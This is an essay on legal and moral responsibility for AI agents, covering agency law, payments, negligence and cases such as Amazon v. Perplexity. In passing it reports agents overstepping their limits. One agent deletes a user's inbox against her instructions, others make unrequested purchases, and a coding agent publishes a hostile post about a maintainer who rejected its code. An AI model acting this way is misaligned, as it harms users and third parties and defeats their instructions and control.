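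Active responsibility matters most for the many-hands problem because it concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. If a provider has agreed to make sure that purchases wait for approval, its failure to do so is enough to hold it responsible, and nobody has to work out afterwards which of a dozen contributors should have thought of requiring approval.

### Meaningful human control

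Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers could prevent such gaps by preserving *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Such control does not require a person to steer the machine at every moment, but it must meet two conditions.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved and the relevant facts of the situation. If the reasons change, the behaviour should change with them. Yue's agent failed this condition when it lost her instruction, because she still had her reason for wanting to see suggestions first but it no longer affected what the agent did. Andrew's agent tracked his wish for a place in the class but ignored the claim of the person who already had one.

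Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand both what the system can do and that they are answerable for it. A user who clicks "approve" on the fortieth request of the day without reading it doesn't meet this condition, even though a human formally approved it.

This is a better answer to Matthias than the claim that somebody always chose to delegate, because it specifies what the choice must be like for blame to be fair. It also answers his objection that putting a human expert behind every machine would defeat the machine's purpose, since people can build control into the design as well as exercise it during the task. But the conditions are hard to measure, and they don't settle whose reasons should count when people disagree, for example when a customer wants an agent to shop in a store whose owner wants it to leave.

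### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish feared that the wrong person would take the blame, rather than nobody, as Matthias feared. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* when the blame falls on them as the nearest human, often despite their having had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation at short notice. Much of the public discussion settled on pilot error.

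Users of agents can easily end up in this role because they typed the instruction, supplied the passwords and may have clicked a button. Yue blamed herself when an agent deleted her inbox against her instructions. The tracing condition can make matters worse if a company meets it only on paper, by requiring users in its terms to supervise the agent at all times.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a "Downstream Principle", which makes each party responsible for what it accepts from the party before it, because it could have refused. The rule is useful against providers, since a company that builds an agent can't excuse a bad action by saying that someone else's model suggested it. But the user is last in the chain, and Burgess gives the user the final responsibility "for using the entire chain of service in the first place".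 He concedes that people often accept the terms of such services "with only half a thought". Being free to refuse a whole product is a weak reason to blame someone for one click inside it. A fairer test is whether the person had the information, time and means to prevent the specific action.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

Legal responsibility doesn't require a mind. Companies, for example, are *legal persons*, which means they can own property, make contracts and be sued in their own name. When Dignum wrote in June 2017, the European Parliament was discussing legal personhood for autonomous systems, and the idea has returned with AI agents. Burgess imagines the law treating an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

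Making an agent legally responsible would let someone it harmed sue it without having to work out which of its many contributors was at fault. If the law required each agent to carry insurance or hold a fund, there would be money to pay the claim.

But that money would have to come from the people who build or use agents, and the law could require them to insure directly without making agents legal persons. Personhood could even leave victims worse off. A provider might give its agent a small fund and then argue that the agent, as a separate person, owes any remaining damages. Companies can abuse their separate status in a similar way, but they at least have human directors who make their decisions and may fear the consequences.

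It is also unclear what the legal person would be. An agent combines a model, a harness, tools and a user's instructions, often from different owners. A provider can run thousands of copies at once or replace the model overnight. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count electronic personhood among the proposals that risk "legal solutionism", the belief that a new legal rule can settle a problem that also depends on how people behave. The case for personhood is weak while there are identifiable companies to sue, but it would be stronger if agents ran for long periods with their own funds and no traceable owner.

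### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026 a United States appeals court had to decide who is acting when an AI agent does something, but only under two statutes on computer access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that the court calls the Assistant. Customers can ask it to find and buy things on Amazon through their own accounts.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Customer Experience Dive reported Perplexity's complaint that Amazon did not believe in a customer's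 right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf".

On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later, before it took effect. At the hearing in June, one appeal judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

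On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, which includes a company but not software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central finding that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

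That finding could not decide the case alone, because the Assistant might have been Perplexity's tool. The court chose between Perplexity and the user by looking at how the software worked:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse them and send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

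Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had accessed the site with the Assistant's help. The court distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. It also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

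This is a reasonable way to read a law about entering computers, but a poor guide to who was in control. Perplexity's servers worked out each step, and a customer who asks for socks has no more control over the individual clicks when the traffic runs through their laptop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the result could differ if a company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, so the same reasoning might have made OpenAI the party that accessed Instacart.

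The ruling also does not decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If the Assistant bought the wrong socks, the customer would have "accessed" Amazon under the CFAA, but the ruling does not settle whether the customer would owe Amazon the price or whether Perplexity would owe the customer compensation. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable "in other contexts, including tort claims" (civil claims for harm). They were also judging only Amazon's chances of success at an early stage, so the question of access is not finally settled either.

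In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers if Perplexity itself is "off the hook". The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. A customer who never saw the traffic between the browser and the servers could therefore become the easiest party to pursue, which is close to what Elish described.

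Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns the route between the Assistant and Amazon, and Amazon can prove it, the August ruling would lose the fact it was based on.

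Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, the evening before. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta, however, had said at the launch that Muse could not see people's passwords. Constantin observes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. In the notice shown to Muse's users, Amazon cited its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

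## Is the user bound by a booking or purchase they did not ask for?

Amazon's notice to Muse's users relied on a contract, and contract law also decides whether a user owes a merchant for something their agent bought without permission. A user who wants their money back can argue that no contract exists, or can ask their bank or card company to reverse the payment. Success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other. A card company may refund a valid purchase, and the merchant can still claim the price from the customer. A bank may also treat a payment as authorised even though the user never owed the merchant anything.

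### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as an employee who orders stock for a shop. The employee is a *legal agent* and the shop's owner is the *principal*. A legal agent's contracts bind the principal if the legal agent had authority, which can be actual or apparent.

*Actual authority* is the permission that the principal, here the user, gave the agent. It can be express or implied, and *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, illustrates both. Telling an AI agent to buy two tickets for a particular concert at up to $400 each gives it express authority. Telling it to place "my regular grocery order every Sunday" also gives it implied authority to settle the details.

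*Apparent authority* exists when the principal's own conduct leads the merchant to reasonably believe that the legal agent has permission. Suppose a shop owner lets an employee order from a wholesaler for years, then privately forbids orders above $500. If the employee orders $800 worth of goods, the owner probably has to pay, because the wholesaler had no way of knowing about the limit. The employee could not have created this authority just by claiming to have it.

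A principal can also approve an unauthorised contract afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If Fowler knew what Operator had done and ate the eggs anyway, he probably ratified the purchase.

Operator had no actual authority to buy those eggs. But because Fowler had logged it in, Instacart received an order from his account, paid for with his saved card, and would have had no way to tell from the order that he had only wanted to see a price. If Operator had been a human assistant, Instacart would have had a good argument for apparent authority.

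Agency law fits AI agents imperfectly. A legal agent is a person or company that agrees to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty, but software can't agree to anything or owe anyone a duty. A principal who has to pay for an unauthorised contract can normally recover the loss from the legal agent, but an AI agent has no money, so the user has to pursue the provider. Apparent authority also depends on the merchant knowing that it is dealing with somebody's representative, but a store that receives an order through a customer's browser may think it is dealing with the customer.

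As of October 2025, courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A court could instead treat the agent as a tool, like the browser it runs in. The order would then be the user's own, and private limits on the agent's authority would be no defence against a merchant who didn't know about them. Agency law usually produces the same result when the merchant is unsuspecting. Under either approach, much depends on whether the merchant had reason to know that the user didn't want the purchase.

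### What the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a US model law from 1999, includes rules for automated contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. The definition is broad enough to include both a user's AI agent and a merchant's automated checkout.

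Section 14 covers how such programs form contracts. In Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with an individual. Fowler therefore couldn't get out of the egg purchase merely because no human had looked at the order.

But the section provides only that a contract *may* be formed in this way. A lack of human review does not by itself prevent a contract, but the section does not bind users to everything their electronic agents do. Section 9, on attribution, and the ordinary law of contract and agency determine whether the order counts as the user's act.

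*From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds much stronger protection for users in section 10. The paper states that individuals may avoid transactions their agents entered into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error". On this reading, Fowler would have had an excellent case, because Operator never gave him the chance to stop the order.

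The wording of section 10 doesn't support this. In the version that appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, with the later conditions as they appear in *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110* (2002), an individual can avoid the effect of an electronic record if:

- the record resulted from "an error made by the individual";
- the individual made it in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person";
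- that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
- the individual promptly reports the error on learning of it, follows reasonable instructions for returning or destroying what they received, and has had no benefit from it.

The only mistakes the rule clearly covers are the user's own, such as when a shopper who wants one printer types 11 and the store's software accepts the order without showing a confirmation page. In an unrequested purchase, software acting for the user makes the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless treats the user's own mistake as an extra case that the rule happens to include.

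One of two arguments for a wider reading is that the agent belongs to the provider, so a user who gives it a careless instruction has made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. But section 10 concerns changes and errors in transmissions between the parties to a transaction, and OpenAI was not a party to the sale of eggs. The argument is stronger where the merchant supplies the agent, as when a customer uses Amazon's shopping assistant in Amazon's own store. Even then, it would cover only the customer's mistakes and not the assistant's.

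The other argument is that if the law counts an agent's order as the user's order, it should also count the agent's error as the user's error. The user would then have made an error in dealing with the merchant's checkout, which is another person's electronic agent. Nevada's version, in Public.Law's *NRS 719.270*, is easier to read this way because it omits the words "by the individual" and refers only to an error made in dealing with the other side's electronic agent.

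This is a reasonable argument, but it would rarely help. The merchant's system has to provide the opportunity to correct the error, and most online stores do so by showing a summary page before payment. Operator went through such a page at Instacart. The user would have to argue that an opportunity given only to the agent doesn't count, which is difficult after arguing that the agent's actions are the user's own. The argument might succeed where the merchant accepts orders directly from software, with no review stage.

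The Future of Privacy Forum also advises providers to add confirmation prompts so that users can't avoid contracts under section 10. Approval steps are a good idea, but as section 10 is worded, a provider's prompt counts only if the provider is also the seller.

Where section 10's special rules don't apply, the section provides that other law does, including the law of mistake. American courts usually release a party from a contract for its own mistake only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A single order for a dozen eggs wouldn't meet either test, but an order for 400 dozen from a household account might.

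### Two international models

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals with the problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislators. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to governments in December 2024, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it.

Article 7 sets out whose action an automated order is. The parties can agree on a procedure for this, such as the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. That person need not have known about each step, and a surprising result alone does not stop the action from being theirs.

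Fowler might reply that he did not use Operator "for that purpose", since he used it to find a price and not to buy anything. This argument would be hard to win under the guide, because the test is objective and Fowler had set the task and stood to receive the eggs. However, attributing the purchase to the user doesn't settle who is liable, and the guide preserves any claim the user may have against a company that supplied the system.

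Article 8 is an optional provision on unexpected actions, for countries that want a specific rule. It prevents the merchant from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The merchant knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The guide describes an action as unexpected if the user would not have made the contract, or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. This covers programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could include a purchase caused by prompt injection.

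Fowler would probably meet the first condition because OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask before ordering. Instacart could point out that OpenAI had also published the rate at which the model failed to ask. The guide accepts that such information can be relevant, but also that users may not readily understand it. Fowler would fail the second condition anyway, because Instacart received what looked like a normal grocery order. A merchant would find it harder to claim ignorance if the order came with a signed mandate setting out what the user had allowed.

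UNCITRAL's approach also supports the narrow reading of UETA. Its guide distinguishes an automated system's unexpected action from a person's typing error when ordering on a website, and leaves typing errors to an older convention. Section 10's rule for individuals resembles that convention's provision on typing errors. Article 8 covers mistakes made by the user's own system, which that provision does not, but it protects the user only when something should have alerted the merchant.

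In April 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation, adopted model rules for what it calls digital assistants. They are not binding law either. The *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* include the relationship between the user and the provider, which UNCITRAL leaves to other law. They cover the assistant's design, its terms of supply, the contracts it makes, and the supplier's liability to third parties. The institute's interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, also makes attribution the first of its eight principles.

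The scope of the European rules is better for consumers. UNCITRAL's rules can only move the loss between the user and the merchant, though neither may have caused the mistake, whereas rules about how the assistant must work apply to the company that can prevent the next mistake. Businesses can also settle these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose, written in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft as of May 2026.

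### When is a payment unauthorised?

Most people who discover a purchase they did not ask for will call their bank before they think about contract law. American law typically limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, provided they notify the bank properly. Many issuers and card networks promise to refund the whole amount. But these limits apply only if the payment was unauthorised in the legal sense, and the test for that depends on how the user paid. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes three sets of rules.

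| Payment | Rules | When the payment counts against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | Whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Debit card or other electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The consumer gave someone credentials to make payments, even if that person then went beyond what the consumer intended |
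| Business payment order or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law | The bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment |

Handing credentials to an agent therefore weakens the user's position most clearly with a bank account or debit card. Goodwin explains that the user is responsible for the transactions that follow unless they had told the bank that they had withdrawn permission, or the bank broke its own security procedures. The rule made sense for a person who lends their card and code to a relative, since the bank can't know what the two of them agreed. It fits poorly when software was supposed to ask the user before acting, but the bank doesn't know about that requirement either.

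The credit card test depends on authority, but it may not be more generous to the user in practice because apparent authority is enough. An agent logged in to the user's account with a working card has most of what a merchant would look for. Goodwin thinks the standard "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. A court could also skip the question of authority. If it treated the agent as the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under computer-access law in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, it could conclude that the cardholder had made the payment.

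Banks seem to take the same view. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) quotes Aaron Painter, head of the identity company Nametag, as saying that if you authorise an AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility". Painter has an interest in selling better identity checks, but his statement agrees with Goodwin's account of the law. He suggests, among other things, giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which at least caps the loss.

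JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers customers have given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Three weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) had described similar limits on services that share customers' bank logins. It also cited an Axios report that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions, which Reuters could not immediately verify.

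A block prevents both the purchase and any dispute over it, but it may also push users towards workarounds. PYMNTS describes one from the payments company Stripe, which gives the agent a single-use virtual card. The agent can't use the card again, but it can still buy the wrong thing the first time.

### How card companies handle disputes

Regulation Z also allows a credit card customer to dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, even when the payment was authorised. This gives a user more grounds to dispute an agent's purchase than the rules for debit cards do.

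In practice, the merchant usually bears the loss when a customer disputes a card payment. The card issuer credits the customer, then recovers the money from the merchant's bank through a *chargeback*, and the bank recovers it from the merchant. If the customer denies authorising the payment, the merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence of authorisation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a merchant can provide that evidence when software placed the order. The firm expects that, without an accepted form of proof, merchants will use their existing fraud controls to block agents.

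This puts much of the cost on a business that may have done nothing wrong. If an agent orders blue shoes when the user wanted black ones, the store that correctly sends blue shoes can lose the sale and face a chargeback. Goodwin warns that customers who simply dislike the agent's choice have an incentive to describe it as a failure of delivery. Merchants with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants can make the agent's provider accept this risk by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

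In June 2026, when Visa announced that ChatGPT would be able to pay with Visa cards, the company's chief product officer, Jack Forestell, said disputes would still depend on whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, report that he also considered the case where both had done their part but "something happened in the middle". He said Visa was changing its systems to prevent this.

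That answer covers prevention but leaves open who pays when prevention fails, although an agent's error is a mistake in the middle. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records. Visa can penalize a provider that breaks these rules, but following them doesn't protect the provider from a claim by its own customer.

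### What American Express covers

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would pay for some agents' mistakes, and released tools for developers who want their agents to use its cards. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, gives commercial reasons for the offer in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026). American Express already handles disputed charges, and he expects agents to improve and customers who trust the system to spend more through its network.

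The cover described in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* is narrower than the announcement suggests, applying only to US credit cards that American Express issues itself. The agent must be registered with the company, use its developer tools and send it the customer's *authenticated purchase intent*, a record of what the customer approved the agent to buy.

An eligible error is a purchase that deviates from this recorded intent. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* gives examples of errors autonomous agents could make, such as choosing the wrong item, size, colour or merchant. The customer must first try to return the purchase if a return is possible. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges caused directly by the error.

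The company may refuse a claim when the request was too subjective to check, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. This is understandable, since nobody can prove that a hotel wasn't "really nice". But the cover therefore works best for users who write precise instructions, and people often use an agent to avoid working out the details.

Under the terms, the cover would apply "in the future", and American Express reserved the right to change those terms. By November, Kiplinger listed the company as the only credit card provider offering protection against agents' incorrect purchases. That month, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, in which the user confirms each purchase, became the first service to use the developer tools. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that wallet purchases carry the usual protections of the customer's card. It remains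 unclear whether the cover for agents' errors would apply when a user asks for one item but approves a cart containing another, because both the request and the approval are evidence of intent.

### "Find headphones, but do not buy them"

Suppose a user gives an agent this instruction, and it orders a $140 pair from a store where the user has an account and a saved card. The instruction was clear, so the agent had no actual authority to place the order. But the store never saw the instruction. It can argue that the user created apparent authority by giving the agent access to the account, or that the agent was just the user's tool. Section 10 of UETA probably doesn't help the user, since the user made no error in dealing with the store. UNCITRAL's article 8 wouldn't help either, unless the store had reason to suspect that something was wrong.

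A court could still decide that a user who let an agent browse from their account did not authorize it to buy, particularly if the store knew it was dealing with an agent. If the store did not know, it has the stronger argument. The user's best option is to cancel immediately, because many online stores treat an order as accepted only when they ship it.

If the user gave the agent debit card details for making payments, the bank can treat a payment as authorised even if it went against the user's instructions. The user has a better case if the agent found and used a saved card that they never meant it to use, because it is then doubtful that they gave anyone credentials for payments. With a credit card, the user can deny that the agent had authority. They can also refuse delivery and dispute the charge for goods they did not accept.

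American Express's new cover wouldn't apply, because it requires a recorded intent to purchase and this user had none. Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that agents can buy only when the cardholder directs them to, so the company's own system should stop the payment. But an agent that uses a card saved at the store may bypass that system. The only scheme that card customers have for agents' errors therefore excludes the most blatant kind of unrequested purchase, and the user has to rely on the ordinary dispute process.

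### "Buy this model for under $150"

Now the user asks for a specific model of headphones and sets a limit of $150, but the agent buys a different model for $140. The agent kept to the price limit but bought the wrong product, so it exceeded its actual authority. The store's claim is stronger than before because the user did send the agent to buy headphones, and the store could not have known which pair the user wanted. The contract almost certainly binds the user.

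The bank will probably treat the payment as authorised too. A complaint that the goods were not delivered "as agreed" should fail, since the store delivered the model that the agent ordered. The simplest solution is to return the goods under the store's returns policy. In the European Union, a consumer can usually withdraw from an online purchase of this kind within 14 days without giving a reason, so it wouldn't matter who made the mistake.

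American Express's cover fits this case best, because the recorded intent names one model and the receipt shows another. If the store refuses the return, the user can claim the $140 and any reasonable costs. If the user had asked only for "the best headphones under $150", any pair within the limit would be an allowed purchase, even if it served the user badly, and American Express might reject the claim as subjective.

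### A connection that nobody could make

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets all the user's stated conditions but has a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. Assume the ticket is non-refundable and the user had allowed such tickets.

The user can argue that permission to book a flight implies that the passenger must be able to use it. This is a reasonable reading, and a human travel agent who ignored it would look incompetent. But the argument concerns only actual authority, and the airline can rely on apparent authority, as the store did. The booking is even harder to disown because it matched the passenger's own criteria.

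The airline knows more than the headphone store. If it sold both flights on one ticket, it knew the length of the connection, so article 8 might help a user who could show that the airline should have recognised the itinerary as unworkable. But some passengers accept tight connections, and the airline may not know who is travelling with bags. If the agent combined tickets from two airlines, both may have been unaware of the connection.

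The user is also unlikely to get the payment reversed, because they authorised a booking and the airline is ready to provide the flights it sold. American Express covers deviations from the recorded intent, but this user's recorded intent included nothing about connection length. A user who had written "at least two hours between flights" would have a claim, so users who understand the risk well enough to mention it get more protection than those who rely on the agent to think of it.

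The user's remaining complaint is against the provider whose agent chose the connection. Goodwin considers this the unsettled part of the law, because the payment rules don't cover it and the outcome will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

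## Who is liable when an agent causes damage?

When an agent harms someone by deleting files they need or publishing false statements about them, claims mostly fall under tort law rather than contract law, and the most widely used tort is negligence. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list, for example, had no contract with Andrew or with anyone who made his agent, whereas a traveller whose agent books an impossible connection can at least argue about the contract with the airline.

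### What a negligence claim has to prove

Under the California Civil Code, people answer for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. Other common-law systems have similar rules. To win, a claimant generally has to prove four things:

- *duty*: the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people like the claimant;
- *breach*: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have;
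- *causation*: the harm would not have happened without the breach;
- *foreseeability*: a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated harm of this kind.

The claimant must also have suffered a loss that courts will compensate, such as physical injury or property damage. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate *pure economic loss*, which is lost money without injury or property damage. Many of the mistakes agents make cause only a loss of money or time.

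Foreseeability is hard to establish for agents in general. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer can't predict which mistake a model will make with a new input, and a user can't predict which steps the agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. If a court required the defendant to have foreseen the exact mechanism of harm, both could escape liability. Some scholars reply that courts can instead ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, and that failures to follow instructions are foreseeable as a class even if each one is a surprise. Yao accepts that this may be enough to establish a duty, but argues that it doesn't help courts divide fault between the user and the developer.

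When an agent causes damage, it is better to ask whether that kind of damage was foreseeable than whether the exact incident was. A driver who runs a red light can be liable for a crash without having foreseen which car would come through the junction.

### A claim against the user

It is hard to prove that a user breached a duty of care, because nobody has settled what ordinary care with an agent looks like. Someone who gives a popular product a clear and lawful instruction, then leaves it to work, is using it as advertised. A negligence claim is stronger if the user turned off the agent's requests for approval, or saw it break a rule and let it continue.

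Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal "hit piece" about him after he rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. A claimant could argue that this was negligent because anyone who lets software publish remarks about real people should read them first. If the post was false and damaged the maintainer's reputation, defamation would be a more natural claim, but the person's failure to read the post would probably matter there too.

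Users have less of an excuse when they pass on an AI's false statements themselves. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and who kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. However, the lawyers had a professional duty to check their sources, and a person using an agent to book a restaurant has no comparable duty.

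Basic causation is usually simpler, because the agent would have done nothing without the user's instruction. But the claimant has to connect the harm to the user's *carelessness*, and a careful user might have given the same instruction. The user can also argue that the result was unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper mainly about criminal law, notes that an agent may depart from its prompt because of errors, misaligned goals or a third party's prompt injection. The unforeseeability argument should get weaker as agent mishaps become common knowledge, though most users will never read the benchmark papers on agent failures.

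### A claim against the provider

A provider probably owes its users reasonable care, in addition to whatever its contract promises them. Its duty to strangers is clearer for physical injury than for financial loss, because manufacturers have long had a duty to take care not to injure bystanders.

To show breach, a claimant needs to identify something a careful provider would have done, such as requiring approval before the agent deletes anything permanently. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects claims that agents were badly designed, lacked safeguards or came without proper warnings. The firm cautions that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established. At present a court would have to decide for itself whether, for example,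 Operator's approval step failed often enough in OpenAI's tests to fall below the standard of care. The answer should depend on what else OpenAI could have done and how much it would have cost, and a fixed block on the final "place order" button would have been cheap to add.

Causation may be the hardest part of the case to prove. The claimant has to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, but the provider usually holds the records, and the agent may act differently if given the same instruction again. Several companies may have made parts of the agent, and each can blame the others. If Yue had sued over her inbox, compaction would have explained only part of what the agent did.

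Foreseeability is easier to prove against a provider than against a user, because providers test their products and often publish the failure rates. Testing less doesn't reliably protect a provider, since courts also consider what a defendant should have known.

A lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and its CEO may settle whether a court will treat a chatbot like other dangerous products. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the complaint includes negligence, gross negligence and *strict liability*, which means liability without proof of fault. The suit concerns ChatGPT's conversations with users, including a teenager who died by suicide, so it won't settle what a provider owes when an agent causes damage while carrying out a task.

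### When a company's own system misinforms a customer

A deployer has a weaker excuse than a user because it chose the system and presented it to customers as its own. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy required customers to apply before travelling.

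Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer to a page with the correct policy. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

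Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which applies when someone carelessly gives false information to a person who reasonably relies on it. The law firm Lerners lists the tribunal's findings on each element: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was wrong, the company had been negligent, and Moffatt lost money by relying on what he read. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses like his, but negligent misrepresentation is one of the main exceptions.

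The decision has little formal weight. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The result is still persuasive, because a customer who asks an airline about its own fares has good reason to believe the answer. But the result doesn't extend easily to a user's agent. If Andrew's agent had told the gym something false, the gym would have had much less reason to rely on it.

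In a later American case, PYMNTS reports, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a human-resources software company, on the theory that its AI screening tool had functioned as a legal agent of the employers who used it. The company that sells a system may therefore be directly liable alongside the deployer, although the court did not find Workday liable.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

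California now bars at least the bluntest form of Air Canada's argument. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. They may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The word "used" extends the ban beyond companies, so a user in Andrew's position could not defend himself in a Californian court by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

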